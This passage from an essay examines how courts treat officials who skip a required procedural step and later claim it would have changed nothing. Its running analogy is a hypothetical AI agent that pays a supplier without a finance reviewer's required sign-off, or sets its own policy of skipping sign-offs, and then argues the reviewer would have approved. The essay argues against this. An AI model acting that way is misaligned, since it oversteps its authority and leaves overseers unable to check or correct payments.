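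This is a prediction, though a cautious one. The Local Government Lawyer's *Lack of consultation sees Court of Appeal quash decision by council* (2026) quotes Lord Justice Dingemans, who put it in the future tense. He accepted that the council might make the same decision after consulting, but could not say it was "highly likely that it will do so". He also declined to hold that the no-difference test can never excuse a failure to consult, since that depends on the facts.

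So English judges do predict, but the rule limits when they may act on a prediction. A judge who thinks the council will probably close the centre anyway can still quash the closure. In the *BUJ* rulings, two courts applied the same words to the same decision and disagreed about whether the missing step mattered.

*Greenfields* shows why asking people is better than predicting their answers. In July 2021 the committee chair barred a councillor named Price from the meeting about the new homes because he had missed part of a site visit. A motion to refuse permission tied at four votes each, and the chair's casting vote defeated it. Price later said he would have voted against the homes, which would have changed the result. But when the committee considered them again in April 2023, he voted in favor. He said the land was no longer being farmed and there were far fewer homes to rent. The motion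 to approve the homes passed by six votes to five, so it would have failed if Price had voted as his earlier opinion suggested. The Court of Appeal held that his exclusion in 2021 no longer mattered, because he had since taken part.

### Who loses when nobody can tell?

In England, as in *Chapman*, the side defending the decision must prove that the missing step made no difference, so the public body usually loses if a judge can't tell what would have happened. The standard of proof is lower than *Chapman*'s "beyond a reasonable doubt."

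Australian courts place the initial burden of proof on the claimant, but it is a light one. In *LPDT* (2024), a man had lost his visa after criminal convictions. The tribunal that reviewed his case had misapplied a government direction on how to weigh his offending, and a lower court had found that this made no difference. The High Court, Australia's highest court, unanimously disagreed. A claimant has to show a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different without the error, but doesn't have to show that it would have been. Once the claimant has done that, the error counts unless the result would inevitably have been the same. This inevitability test closely resembles *Simplex*, so a public body that could satisfy the English "highly likely" test might still lose in Australia.

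The US Supreme Court was much more willing to leave a decision standing in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal agency had prepared an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages and approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court threw out the approval because the agency had not fully studied the effects of drilling and refining the extra oil. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study those effects and that judges should defer substantially to agencies on how far such reviews must go. It added that a deficient review does not necessarily require a court to overturn an approval, at least if there is no reason to believe that the agency might reject the project after expanding the review.

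The Court did not need that last remark to reach its result, since it had found nothing wrong with the review. But the remark reverses the English starting point, because an approval will normally stand if nobody can say what a fuller review would have led to. It also narrows what counts as a different result. In *Greenfields* it was enough that the developer's payment might have changed, whereas under *Seven County* residents would have needed some reason to think that the council might refuse the homes altogether.

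Part of the contrast comes from the kind of step involved. The US agency had published a huge review that left some topics out, whereas Bromley had not consulted the learners at all. Giving an official the benefit of the doubt is easier to justify when they carried out the step but might have been more thorough. An agent that pays a supplier without asking anyone has, like Bromley, skipped the step entirely.

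### What counts as proof

English judges expect the public body to produce evidence that the missing step made no difference, partly because it knows how it made the decision and the claimant usually doesn't. Public bodies also owe the court a duty of candour, which requires a full and accurate account of the relevant facts, including those that help the other side. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026) advises public bodies to submit this evidence early, alongside any argument that they did nothing wrong.

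A claimant can't simply stay silent, though. The High Court judge in *Bradbury* remarked that in seven months the claimant hadn't found a new point that objectors might have made. The residents in *Greenfields* could point to an obvious gap between the developer's estimate and its payment. Green and Rowlands describe a case in which migrants complained that the Home Office had not given them digital proof of their status, but never clearly identified the decision they were challenging. The Court of Appeal refused them a remedy because the Home Office had not had a fair chance to gather evidence in reply.

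The public body should produce its evidence at the first hearing, and the evidence should bear on the decision under challenge. Before the appeal in *Hippolyte*, the Home Office found internal emails from December 2021 in which an official saw no reason to make an exception for the claimant. Her solicitors had asked for such documents in 2023, but the Home Office had replied that searching for them would be disproportionate. Singh doubted that the emails were admissible so late, and they did not persuade him that a refusal was highly likely. They were also a year older than the application, so at best they showed what one official had thought before seeing it. In *Bradbury*, the park authority tried to submit evidence about the state of the river two years after the vote, and the Court of Appeal rejected it as irrelevant to the appeal.

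The evidence does not all have to predate the decision. The assessments in *Bradbury* were finished after the vote, but they were convincing because they closely followed versions from 2021 and 2022, so nobody could suspect that officials had written them to rescue the decision. In a 2025 case about a ban on XL Bully dogs, also in Green and Rowlands, the government's first three assessments of how the ban would affect disadvantaged groups were inadequate, but a fourth met the legal standard. The trial judge relied on the fourth in refusing a remedy, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the claimant's appeal. Carrying out the step late provides better evidence than guessing how it would have gone, although officials who have already announced a decision have a reason to confirm it.

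An advocate's argument can't replace missing evidence. In *Greenfields*, the official who had calculated the developer's payment gave a witness statement that omitted the cost of the roadworks and the names of the other developments sharing it. The council's barrister tried to reconstruct the calculation in court from an email attached to someone else's statement and from passages in long reports. Singh criticised this approach, saying that a witness should give judges a clear account of how the public body made its decision, so that they don't have to piece one together from scattered documents.

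The Court of Appeal had no evidence that the council had fixed the payment the way the barrister calculated it, although the barrister's total of £776,043 looked persuasive because it came within £1,000 of the developer's estimate. A skilled advocate who knows the answer the client needs can often find figures that lead to it. An agent that skips a sign-off and then explains why the reviewer would have approved is in much the same position. Its explanation may fit every document on file, but it still comes from the party that skipped the step, and the reviewer is the one who can say what they would have checked.

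## Has the law let officials skip a step in advance because it would be useless?

Bromley council and the Isle of Wight Council argued that the steps they had missed would have changed nothing, but only after they were sued. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made that judgment in advance in 2021, when it chose not to read part of the applications it was reviewing because its experience suggested that this part could not change its decision.

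### The marketing plans that officials did not read

US law forbids companies from selling a new tobacco product unless the FDA finds it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". For an e-cigarette, officials weigh the benefit to smokers who might switch to it against the risk to young people who might start using it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions*, more than 500 companies applied for over 6.5 million products, and a court had set the agency a deadline.

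The FDA had told manufacturers that their plans for keeping products away from minors, such as by checking buyers' ages or limiting how much one customer can buy, would be "critical". These were called marketing plans. The FDA rejected applications from two sellers of fruit-, candy- and dessert-flavored e-cigarette liquids because they had no strong scientific evidence that their liquids had benefits over tobacco-flavored ones. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), officials left the companies' marketing plans unread "for the sake of efficiency". No plan they had seen before had overcome the risk that flavored products pose to young people, so they concluded that no plan could save an otherwise inadequate application.

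This is predicted futility, and the forecast was reasonable because a promise to check customers' ages can't supply a missing clinical trial. But a plan could still have mattered. The officials had to weigh benefits against risks, and a plan that kept minors away would have reduced the risks. They were relying on every plan being like those they had already seen.

The companies took the FDA to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In January 2024 the full court set the denials aside, partly because the agency had called the plans critical and then ignored them. The FDA did not ask the Supreme Court to review that finding of error, so the remaining dispute was whether to excuse the error.

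The agency had told the Fifth Circuit (2024) that there was nothing special about these applications and that it would deny them again. In the Supreme Court it offered stronger evidence. After turning these companies down, it had read plans from other manufacturers that were "materially indistinguishable" from theirs, and it had denied those applications too.

Later decisions in similar cases are stronger evidence than a promise, but they have two weaknesses here. Someone has to read two plans to know that they are alike, so the FDA could make this argument only by relying on the kind of reading it had earlier called unnecessary. The later denials also came from the agency that had skipped the step, so they are good evidence of what the FDA would have decided (verdict futility) but weaker evidence of what a careful, open-minded reader would have found. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the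 FDA could not cite a case in which the Court had excused an agency's legal mistake because the agency's own later decision showed it would have reached the same result.

### Why the Supreme Court left the question open

American courts have two conflicting rules for agencies that make mistakes. The first, the remand rule, comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had given a bad reason for a decision and asked the Supreme Court to uphold the decision for a different reason. The Court refused, because Congress had given the decision to the agency, and "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment". A court that finds an error therefore normally sends the matter back to the agency, even if it can guess what the agency will do next.

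The other rule is harmless error. Congress told courts in 1946 to take "due account" of whether an agency's mistake was prejudicial. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), officials had sent a veteran an incomplete notice about the evidence for his disability claim. The Supreme Court read that instruction as the ordinary harmless-error rule from civil cases and required the person complaining to show harm.

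The Fifth Circuit had relied on *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), in which the Supreme Court repeated the remand rule and added that there may be no need to send a case back if the law *required* the agency to decide as it did. The Fifth Circuit treated this as the only exception. On that view, the manufacturer's auditor could excuse a missing sign-off only if the reviewer had no choice but to approve. The FDA relied on *Sanders*. On the broadest reading of that case, the auditor could excuse the omission whenever the reviewer would have approved.

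The justices unanimously held that the Fifth Circuit had read *Calcutt* too broadly, since its reading would require courts to send back almost every flawed decision. They suggested that the FDA's reading of *Sanders* may also go too far. They pointed to another accepted exception to the remand rule, for an error that clearly "had no bearing on the procedure used or the substance of [the] decision reached". For example, an agency might base a decision on many factual findings, only one of which is unsound. The exception less clearly covers an agency that never looked at the material, since that omission is itself a fault in the procedure. The justices also quoted Judge Henry Friendly, who wrote in 1969 that courts should generally send a case back even when they see a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result by better reasoning.

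The justices did not choose a test for harmless error, a problem they called "vexing". They also did not decide whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans was harmless, because by then the agency had asked only for the right test and a fresh hearing. They vacated the Fifth Circuit's ruling and told it to reconsider without reading *Calcutt* so broadly. Mealey's *E-Liquid Companies Prepare New FDA Challenge After Partial High Court Loss* (2025) reports that on June 25, 2025, the two companies asked the full Fifth Circuit to hear new arguments on the question.

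### When a forecast turns into a rule

In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit decided a related dispute about a different omission, *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*. The FDA required makers of flavored e-cigarettes to show that their products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones did. In 2022 it had extended this standard to menthol in internal memos, without inviting public comment. Three judges held that the standard was a binding rule, which federal law did not allow the agency to make without first publishing a proposal and considering the public's comments.

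The FDA replied that it had judged each application on its facts, which agencies are free to do. The judges did not believe this, because the agency had denied applications for more than a million flavored products, which could hardly all have had the same relevant facts. They thought officials had simply denied any application that lacked the right kind of study. Manufacturers learned of the standard only when the FDA turned them down, and they had no chance to add the missing study.

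Two months earlier, in *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Wilson (2026) had described the same standard differently, as a flexible method that left manufacturers free to prove their case. That case was decided under a different statute, so the two rulings can both stand, but they show that it is hard to tell a habit of judgment from a fixed rule.

The judges in *NicQuid* vacated the denials without asking whether comments would have changed the FDA's decision. But Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), by the companies' own lawyers, acknowledges that the companies still can't lawfully sell the products and that the FDA may adopt the same standard again through the proper procedure. The ruling also didn't settle whether officials may leave a marketing plan unread. In NicQuid's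 own case, officials had considered the company's proposed sales restrictions and dismissed them as nothing new.

*NicQuid* matters here because the forecast in *Wages* worked as a policy. Officials who conclude that no plan will ever help are no longer predicting the outcome of individual cases. Likewise, an agent that skips sign-off for every invoice from a long-standing supplier has set a new payment policy for the company, whatever it believes about each invoice.

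### Employers and "utterly useless" consultation

British employment law comes closer to allowing what the FDA did. In August 1982 A E Dayton Services decided to replace its four van drivers with a smaller sales and delivery team. It told one of the drivers, a Mr Polkey, that he was redundant and sent him home the same day, without having warned or consulted him. A tribunal criticized the company for this but rejected his claim of unfair dismissal because it thought consultation would have made no difference.

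In *Polkey v A E Dayton Services* (1987), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the tribunal should have judged whether the employer acted reasonably given what it knew when it dismissed Polkey. An employer that doesn't consider consultation hasn't acted reasonably just because a tribunal later finds that consultation would have been pointless.

But the judges left an exception. An employer might act reasonably in skipping consultation if it could reasonably conclude, on the facts it knew at the time, that consultation would be "utterly useless". Lord Bridge confined this to exceptional circumstances. Because the dismissal can then be fair, the exception is something like advance permission to skip the step, and it is given to the employer, whose conduct the step is supposed to restrain.

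An employer that uses that licence takes a risk, because an independent tribunal can later decide that the forecast was unreasonable. "Utterly useless" is also a hard test to meet in a redundancy case. Without asking, the employer can't easily rule out that someone in Polkey's position would offer to retrain, accept a lower-paid job or point out that a colleague wants to leave.

If the employer should have consulted, the chance that it would have dismissed the worker anyway still affects the compensation. If a worker has lost £20,000 and the tribunal sees a 60% chance that they would have lost the job even after a fair procedure, it reduces the award by 60%, to £8,000. At 100%, this part of the compensation is zero, but the dismissal is still unfair. The tribunal can therefore account for uncertainty in proportion, for both sides, instead of deciding whether the worker would have lost the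 job anyway. This works because money can be divided. An auditor can't reverse 40% of a supplier payment in the same way, although a company could use the probability to decide how severe a penalty should be.

Parliament later tried a more lenient rule. From October 2004 to April 2009, an employer's failure to follow a procedure did not by itself make a dismissal unfair if the employer could show that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Parliament then repealed the rule, which restored *Polkey*. The repeal is weak evidence that the rule itself had failed, because Parliament repealed it along with a wider set of workplace dispute procedures that employers and workers had found too complicated.

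### Police who don't knock

American police with a search warrant must normally knock and announce themselves before forcing a door. Wisconsin's highest court had let them skip this step in every serious drug case, because drug dealers are often armed and can flush evidence. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that blanket exception in *Richards v. Wisconsin* (1997).

The justices gave two reasons. First, some drug searches carry little of the risk that justified the exception, for instance when the only people at home have no connection with the dealing. Second, lawyers could make the same argument about other crimes, such as bank robbery, until little was left of the duty to knock. The FDA's forecast about marketing plans had the first weakness too, since it covered plans that might have been unusual.

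Police may still skip the knock in a particular case, but only if they have a reasonable suspicion that announcing themselves would be dangerous or futile, or would let someone destroy evidence. They must be able to justify that suspicion to a judge if the suspect challenges the search. The Court said that the standard was "not high".

Steiney Richards lost under this test. Police in Madison had asked a magistrate for permission to enter his hotel room without knocking, and the magistrate had refused. One officer then went to the door dressed as a maintenance man. Richards opened it on the chain, saw a uniformed officer behind the first and slammed it shut, and the police broke in a few seconds later. The Court upheld the entry because the officers had seen Richards's reaction at the door, which the magistrate could not have known about.

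The fact that the police overrode a magistrate's refusal and won does little to support the supplier agent. The police relied on a new event they had witnessed, and they had to act urgently because cocaine can be flushed away in moments. The agent has no new information about the invoice, and waiting until five costs the company a discount.

The after-the-fact check on officers has also weakened. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use what the police find even if the police wrongly failed to knock. The main remedies are now lawsuits and police discipline, so officers have less to lose if they wrongly predict that knocking would be useless.

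### Warrants that police could have had

Courts are much stricter when police skip the warrant itself. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents recorded a gambler's calls by attaching a microphone to the outside of a phone booth. They had good grounds for suspicion and took care to record only him. The government argued that the agents had done no more than a judge could have authorized. The Supreme Court accepted this but still reversed the conviction, because "this restraint was imposed by the agents themselves, not by a judicial officer".

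Prosecutors later found a possible way around this in *Nix v. Williams* (1984). An Iowa detective had unlawfully questioned Robert Williams, who then led the police to the body of a murdered ten-year-old girl. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area, and they had stopped only because Williams was cooperating. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence from the body because the prosecution had shown that the searchers would have found it anyway. Under this inevitable-discovery rule, the prosecution only has to prove that lawful discovery was more likely than not.

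Several federal appeals courts have rejected the argument that a discovery was inevitable because police had strong grounds for a warrant and a judge would have granted one. In *United States v. Johnson* (1994), police lawfully entered an apartment to free a 14-year-old girl whom a man was holding there. Once she was safe, they had time to get a warrant, but they took the man's guns from a closet without one. The Sixth Circuit would not excuse this. If it were enough that a judge would have granted a warrant, police who could get one would never need to ask.

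The *Nix* court limited its own rule in a similar way when it said that inevitable discovery rests on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment". A court could check that searchers in Iowa were working through a search area, but when nobody has applied to a magistrate, the magistrate has done nothing for a court to check.

Some courts will excuse a missing warrant, but they require more than a good chance that the police would have obtained one. In *United States v. Souza* (2000), the Tenth Circuit accepted an inevitable-discovery argument because an officer had started preparing the warrant application before the unlawful search and the grounds for a warrant were very strong. The Seventh Circuit went further in *United States v. Tejada* (2008) and was willing to excuse a missing warrant if the police would almost certainly have obtained one.

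Police who search without a warrant can sometimes fix the omission by applying for one afterward. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents broke into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, left, and then applied for a warrant without mentioning what they had seen. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the agents would have applied anyway and the break-in had not influenced the magistrate. The magistrate still decided whether to issue the warrant, though only after the agents had broken in.

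### When public comment is "unnecessary"

The Administrative Procedure Act expressly lets US agencies skip a step in advance. They must normally invite public comment before they adopt a regulation, but they can skip this if they have good cause to find comment "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". They must publish the finding and their reasons with the regulation.

Courts read "unnecessary" narrowly. The D.C. Circuit held in 2001 that it applies to routine changes that matter little to the industry or the public, such as correcting a misprint. The test is whether anyone would have reason to comment, not whether the agency expects to be persuaded.

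On April 9, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to repeal regulations that conflict with recent Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without public comment where the good-cause exception allows it. Its argument is that comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. That is persuasive when a court has already struck down the regulation, because no comment could bring it back, but much less so when officials have to work out for themselves that a regulation is unlawful. *Loper Bright* (2024), one of the decisions listed in the memorandum, changed how judges interpret statutes but did not identify which of thousands of regulations are invalid. Public comment would have let people who disagree with the agency's legal view challenge it.

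The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in 1982 from energy regulators, who had revoked a rule on natural-gas prices without seeking public comment and said that the rule was defective anyway. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies must use the same procedure to repeal a rule as they used to make it.

An agency that expects no serious objections to a rule can test that forecast by publishing a "direct final rule", which takes effect on a set date unless someone sends in a serious objection. In May 2025, the Department of Energy tried to drop accessibility requirements this way for new buildings that it helps to fund. People objected, and the department postponed the change. Because the procedure still allowed objections, the department found out that its forecast was wrong.

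Since the memorandum, the Fifth Circuit has reached different results in other disputes over missing public comment. In *NicQuid*, the court made the FDA start again. But in an unpublished ruling about semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, it held that any error in failing to seek comment was harmless. Neither case concerned the repeal of a regulation or tested the president's argument.

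### Who forecasts, and who checks

| Step | Who makes the forecast | On what evidence | One case or a class | Who checks afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a marketing plan | The officials who would read it | Plans from other companies | A class | A court; the Supreme Court left open whether to excuse the omission |
| Consulting a worker before dismissal | The employer | Facts it knew at the time | One case | A tribunal, which can award compensation |
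| Knocking before a search | The police at the door | What they know about this search | One case | A judge, although the evidence usually stays in |
| Getting a warrant | The police, but the forecast alone does not excuse them | Their grounds for suspicion | One case | A judge, who can exclude the evidence |
| Inviting public comment | The agency | Reasons it must publish | Everyone the regulation affects | A court, if someone sues |

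The law accepts forecasts about a single case more often than forecasts about a class, but the table has exceptions. Police who search without a warrant may have excellent evidence about one suspect, yet most courts reject their forecast that a judge would have approved the search. Agencies may skip public comment on a regulation that covers a whole industry if the change is trivial.

The purpose of each step better explains when the law lets officials skip it. A knock gives people warning, and someone who has already seen the police doesn't need it. Consultation gives an employer information and the worker a hearing, but the employer still makes the decision. A warrant requirement gives the decision to someone other than the police. If the police could skip it whenever they correctly predicted the answer, they would be making the decision themselves. The sign-off that the supplier agent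 needs is like a warrant, because the company gave the reviewer the power to release the money. *Polkey* would be a better guide if the agent had the final say and the reviewer only advised it.

The permitted omissions are also hard to hide. A dismissed worker knows that nobody consulted them, people know when the police have broken down their door, and an agency has to publish its reasons for skipping comment. Those affected can then complain to someone with the power to examine the forecast. Katz, by contrast, did not know that anyone was listening, and a finance reviewer who is in a meeting until five may never learn there was a payment to approve.

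## How often are judgments of "no difference" wrong?

A judge who excuses a missing consultation and a police officer who skips a knock both conclude that the step would have changed nothing. Nobody has measured how often such conclusions are wrong, because the decision that would have followed a proper procedure is usually never made. The indirect evidence comes from convicted people whom DNA tests later cleared, from experiments with judges and mock jurors, and from decisions that officials had to make a second time.

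Some of this evidence concerns merits futility and some concerns verdict futility. A DNA test can show that the original result was wrong, but showing that a proper procedure would have changed that result requires a second decision, or a good imitation of one.

### People whom DNA tests cleared

Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008) traces the cases of the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA tests after conviction. Almost all had been in prison for rape, murder or both. In 133 of the cases, at least one court had given written reasons for its decision on an appeal, so Garrett could record which arguments the defendants raised and how judges answered.

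Ronnie Bullock was one of them. An Illinois court sentenced him to sixty years for raping a nine-year-old girl, after she and another young victim picked him out of lineups. The appeals court rejected all his arguments, and Garrett lists the ruling among those that described the evidence of guilt as overwhelming. A test of the victim's underwear cleared Bullock after he had spent eleven and a half years in prison.

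To find out whether courts had treated these people unusually, Garrett built a comparison group. He matched each of the 121 who had a written decision and no death sentence with someone convicted of the same crimes in the same state, whose appeal led to a decision in the same year but whose case involved no DNA test. Bullock's match was Daniel Holland, another Illinois man serving sixty years for rape and kidnapping. Nobody knows how many people in the comparison group are innocent.

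Courts had called an error harmless in the cases of 43 of the 133 exonerees (32%), but judges had often rejected the argument and added that any error would have been harmless anyway. For 21 people (16%), a court agreed that the argument was valid and still denied relief because the error was harmless. That is about a third of the exonerees for whom any court had found a valid argument. Findley (2009), in *Innocence Protection in the Appellate Process*, reads the 32% as cases in which judges found an error and then excused it, but Garrett's breakdown puts that figure at 16%. Courts had also told 13 people (10%) that the evidence against them was overwhelming.

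In the comparison group, courts called an error harmless for 26%, excused a valid complaint for 11%, and described the evidence as overwhelming for 8%. (Wetmore mistakenly presents these as further figures about the exonerees.) The gaps between the two groups are small enough to be due to chance. Excluding death penalty cases, courts also reversed convictions at nearly the same rate, 9% for the exonerees and 10% for the comparison group. If courts were good at identifying the guilty when they ruled errors harmless, the innocent group should have received noticeably fewer of those rulings.

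Ron Williamson's case shows how judges can misread the strength of evidence. Oklahoma prosecuted him for the 1982 murder of Debra Carter, relying on hair comparisons, informants and his account of a dream, which prosecutors treated as a confession. As Wetmore recounts, the state's appeal court accepted that the trial had errors but thought the supposed confession and the circumstantial evidence outweighed them. In 1995 a federal judge threw out the conviction, citing the "weakness of the case". DNA tests in 1999 cleared Williamson and identified the killer as Glenn Gore, a key prosecution witness.

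Wetmore argues that when judges say other evidence outweighed an error, they commonly cite the leading sources of wrongful convictions: mistaken eyewitnesses, unreliable forensic science, false confessions and paid informants. Garrett's data are consistent with this concern, since eyewitnesses testified against 79% of the 200 exonerees and were wrong every time, yet no court reversed a conviction because the police had obtained the identification unfairly.

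But a DNA test can't settle whether an error affected the verdict. In 1989 a Connecticut jury convicted James Tillman of kidnapping and sexually assaulting a woman who had identified him. He argued on appeal that the trial judge had given the jury poor instructions about her identification. The state's highest court answered that even if he was right, better instructions would not have changed the outcome. DNA cleared Tillman in 2006, and Wetmore concludes that the errors courts had excused contributed to his conviction. But the test proves only that the verdict was wrong. Jurors who had heard perfect instructions might still have believed the victim.

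Something like this happened to Ronald Cotton, another of Garrett's exonerees. North Carolina's highest court ordered a new trial in 1987 because the first jury had not heard evidence that pointed to another man. The second jury also convicted Cotton, and he stayed in prison until DNA testing cleared him in 1995.

Garrett's study also can't give an error rate for harmless-error rulings, and he does not claim that it does. Everyone in his main group was innocent, so any judge who relied on their guilt was bound to be wrong. An error rate would also require a count of the correct rulings. If the 21 people whose valid complaints courts excused came from a pool of 210 such rulings, the courts were wrong about guilt at least 10% of the time, but in a pool of 21,000 the known mistakes would be 0.1%.

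The group also doesn't represent wrongly convicted people in general. Few crimes leave DNA that can identify the culprit, so people wrongly convicted of robbery, for example, rarely appear in it. Innocent people who won their appeals and went free are also missing, because they never needed a DNA test, and their absence makes appeal courts look worse than they are. Findley thinks this second distortion is small, partly because some of the exonerees had won an appeal and partly because the comparison group won at a similar rate. The comparison group's rate is weak support, because it shows how often such appeals succeed but not how many of the winners were innocent.

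### Experiments with judges and mock jurors

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can show people the same case with and without the error. Wallace and Kassin (2012), in *Harmless Error Analysis*, gave 132 judges from three states a summary of a murder case and varied whether the defendant had confessed, how hard the police had pressed him, and how strong the other evidence was.

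The judges recognized that a confession obtained under high pressure was coerced and that the trial court should not have admitted it. When the other evidence was weak, the confession still made them much more likely to find the defendant guilty. But when the researchers asked them directly whether admitting the confession had been harmless, the judges largely set it aside. This supports Judge Traynor's insistence that appeal judges keep the question of harmlessness separate from the question of guilt. It is less reassuring about busy courts that, as Judge Edwards suspected, go straight to the question of guilt.

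*An Empirical Method for Harmless Error* (Winkelman, Yokum and colleagues, 2014) reported a more favorable result for judges. The study tried to measure the effect of errors in three real cases. The researchers gave 489 mock jurors trial summaries that either included the error or left it out. The participants did not know the purpose of the study or the original verdict. For each case, the researchers compared how often the two groups would convict. The researchers' conclusions about harm closely matched those of the judges.

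This is evidence against the idea that harmless-error rulings are guesswork. It also addresses the legal question of how the error affected a jury, whereas an exoneration shows only that the defendant was innocent. The judges had every disadvantage that critics describe, since they had only a written record and knew that a jury had convicted. They still reached the same conclusion as people who didn't know the outcome.

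But three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and Winkelman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They also warn that courts would have to consider its statistical power, or ability to detect real effects. If the 489 participants were spread evenly over six versions, each version had about 80 readers, and chance could produce a gap of up to about 15 percentage points in conviction rates between two versions. An experiment of that size would often miss a modest effect, and a judge who also missed it would appear to agree with the experiment.

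A modest effect on individual jurors can matter a great deal in a close case. *Measuring Fairness* (Edwards, 2026) models how jurors' first votes turn into a verdict. In one real rape case, a change in the legal instructions made individual jurors 12 percentage points more likely to convict. In the model, this made a conviction by the whole jury about 26 points more likely, because most juries would have started out deeply divided.

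Edwards then applied the model to surveys about six cases in which courts had ruled on the effect of an error. He suggested tolerating a change of up to 10 percentage points in the probability of the outcome.

| Case | What went wrong | Estimated effect on the chance of conviction or a death sentence | Who had to prove their point | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | Lawyer left out evidence of childhood abuse and war injuries | +30.4 points | Prisoner | Harmful |
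| Washington | Lawyer left out evidence of good character | −1.1 points | Prisoner | Not harmful |
| Fulminante | Coerced confession | +8.6 points | State | Not proved harmless |
| Hopkins | Coerced confession | −1.0 point | State | Harmless |
| Chapman | Prosecutor's remarks about silence | +15.6 points | State | Not proved harmless |
| Lee | Prosecutor's use of a co-defendant's statements | +4.0 points | Prisoner | Not proved harmful |

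The method agreed with the courts in all six cases. This is a second result in the judges' favor, but the perfect agreement is partly due to the burden of proof. In *Fulminante*, *Chapman* and *Lee*, the surveys were too small to show whether the effect was above or below 10 points, so the side with the burden of proof lost. In *Fulminante*, the best estimate is below that threshold, and Edwards acknowledges that a larger survey might have vindicated the justices who thought the confession harmless. Based on the best estimates alone, the method would have agreed with the courts in five of the six cases.

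Fulminante's later history doesn't settle the matter either. Arizona retried him without the coerced confession, and a second jury convicted him. But prosecutors had used other inadmissible evidence, so the state's highest court ordered a third trial, and Fulminante pleaded guilty to kidnapping and second-degree murder instead.

Judges do less well when they use their own opinion of guilt to predict a jury's verdict. In an earlier article, Edwards draws on a study by Kalven and Zeisel, who asked the judges in 3,567 American criminal trials how they would have decided. Excluding hung juries, judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. The judge would have convicted when the jury acquitted in 19%, and the reverse happened in 3%. A later study by Eisenberg and colleagues found 75% agreement, with judges similarly more inclined than juries to convict.

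Edwards treats the 22% disagreement as an error rate for predictions, but the judges were giving their own verdicts, not forecasting the jury's. The figures are better evidence against the guilt-based approach, in which a judge decides whether the remaining evidence proves guilt. The judges would have convicted in 83% of the trials. If they had assumed that every jury would agree, they would have been wrong in the 23% of those trials where the jury acquitted. The rate is probably lower in appeals over harmless error, since one jury has already voted to convict.

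### When officials had to decide again

When a court cancels an official decision and the official has to make it again, researchers can see what a proper procedure leads to. Three studies have followed up such cases, in Australia, the United States and England.

Creyke and McMillan's *Judicial Review Outcomes* (2004) examined what Australian federal agencies did after judges set aside their decisions over roughly a decade from the mid-1980s. About 60% of the people who had won in court later got a favorable result. Schuck and Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) followed cases that US federal appeals courts sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s, and found that the challengers obtained major changes in about 40% of them. Bondy, Platt and Sunkin's *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (2015) used lawyers' reports on English cases from around 2010 to 2012. When public bodies made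 their decisions again, the claimant did better roughly four times out of five.

These studies test a claim of futility more directly than exonerations do. An official who says "we would have decided the same way" is predicting what their own agency would have done, and in these studies the same agency decides the same matter again after following the law. We can therefore check the prediction without settling who was right on the merits. If the Home Office had first refused someone like Jeanell Hippolyte without considering an exception, and then granted one after considering it, the prediction that the step was useless would have been false.

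The three percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared. A "major change" in an American agency's position is harder to achieve than a result that leaves an English claimant somewhat better off. If the Isle of Wight Council approves the homes in Ryde again but makes the developer pay more for the roads, residents who wanted a better agreement would count that as a success, unlike those who wanted no homes at all.

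The samples contain only decisions that judges agreed to cancel, so the percentages also aren't error rates for judges who find that a step made no difference. When a judge is convinced that the outcome would be the same, the decision usually stands and nobody makes it again. The English cases date from before Parliament loosened the test in 2015, so the study probably includes some that judges would refuse to reopen today, but it still excludes the most hopeless ones. The rate of changed outcomes among cases that judges call futile could therefore be far below 40%.

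Other factors may bias the results in the same direction. Lawsuits are expensive, so people are more likely to sue when they think they could gain from a second decision. Circumstances can change while the case is in court, so a different result may reflect new facts rather than the step the official left out. An agency that has just lost may also change its decision to avoid another lawsuit. The English researchers depended on lawyers who were willing to answer, and lawyers may be more eager to report a victory that ended up helping their client.

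One bias works in the opposite direction, because officials have a reason to confirm a decision they have already defended. Some second decisions may therefore come out the same even though a fair first hearing would have gone differently.

Even with these biases, the studies are hard to reconcile with a general presumption that sending a decision back is a waste of time. In the weakest of the three results, 40% of challengers obtained a major change. The studies are much less informative about routine approvals. They cover agencies that had broken the law and faced a determined opponent, whereas a finance reviewer may reject only one invoice in several hundred. The 40% figure is therefore not a reasonable estimate of how many skipped sign-offs would have ended in rejection.

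Measuring the error rate properly would require officials to redecide a random sample of the cases that judges had declared futile, and no court does this. A company whose AI agent skips reviews has the same gap in its data, because it never learns what the reviewer would have said.

### Why people misjudge

One explanation for mistaken rulings is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. An appeal judge always knows that the jury convicted. Findley and Scott, whom Edwards quotes, argue that hindsight bias makes a conviction look "both inevitable and a sound decision", even if the trial was flawed.

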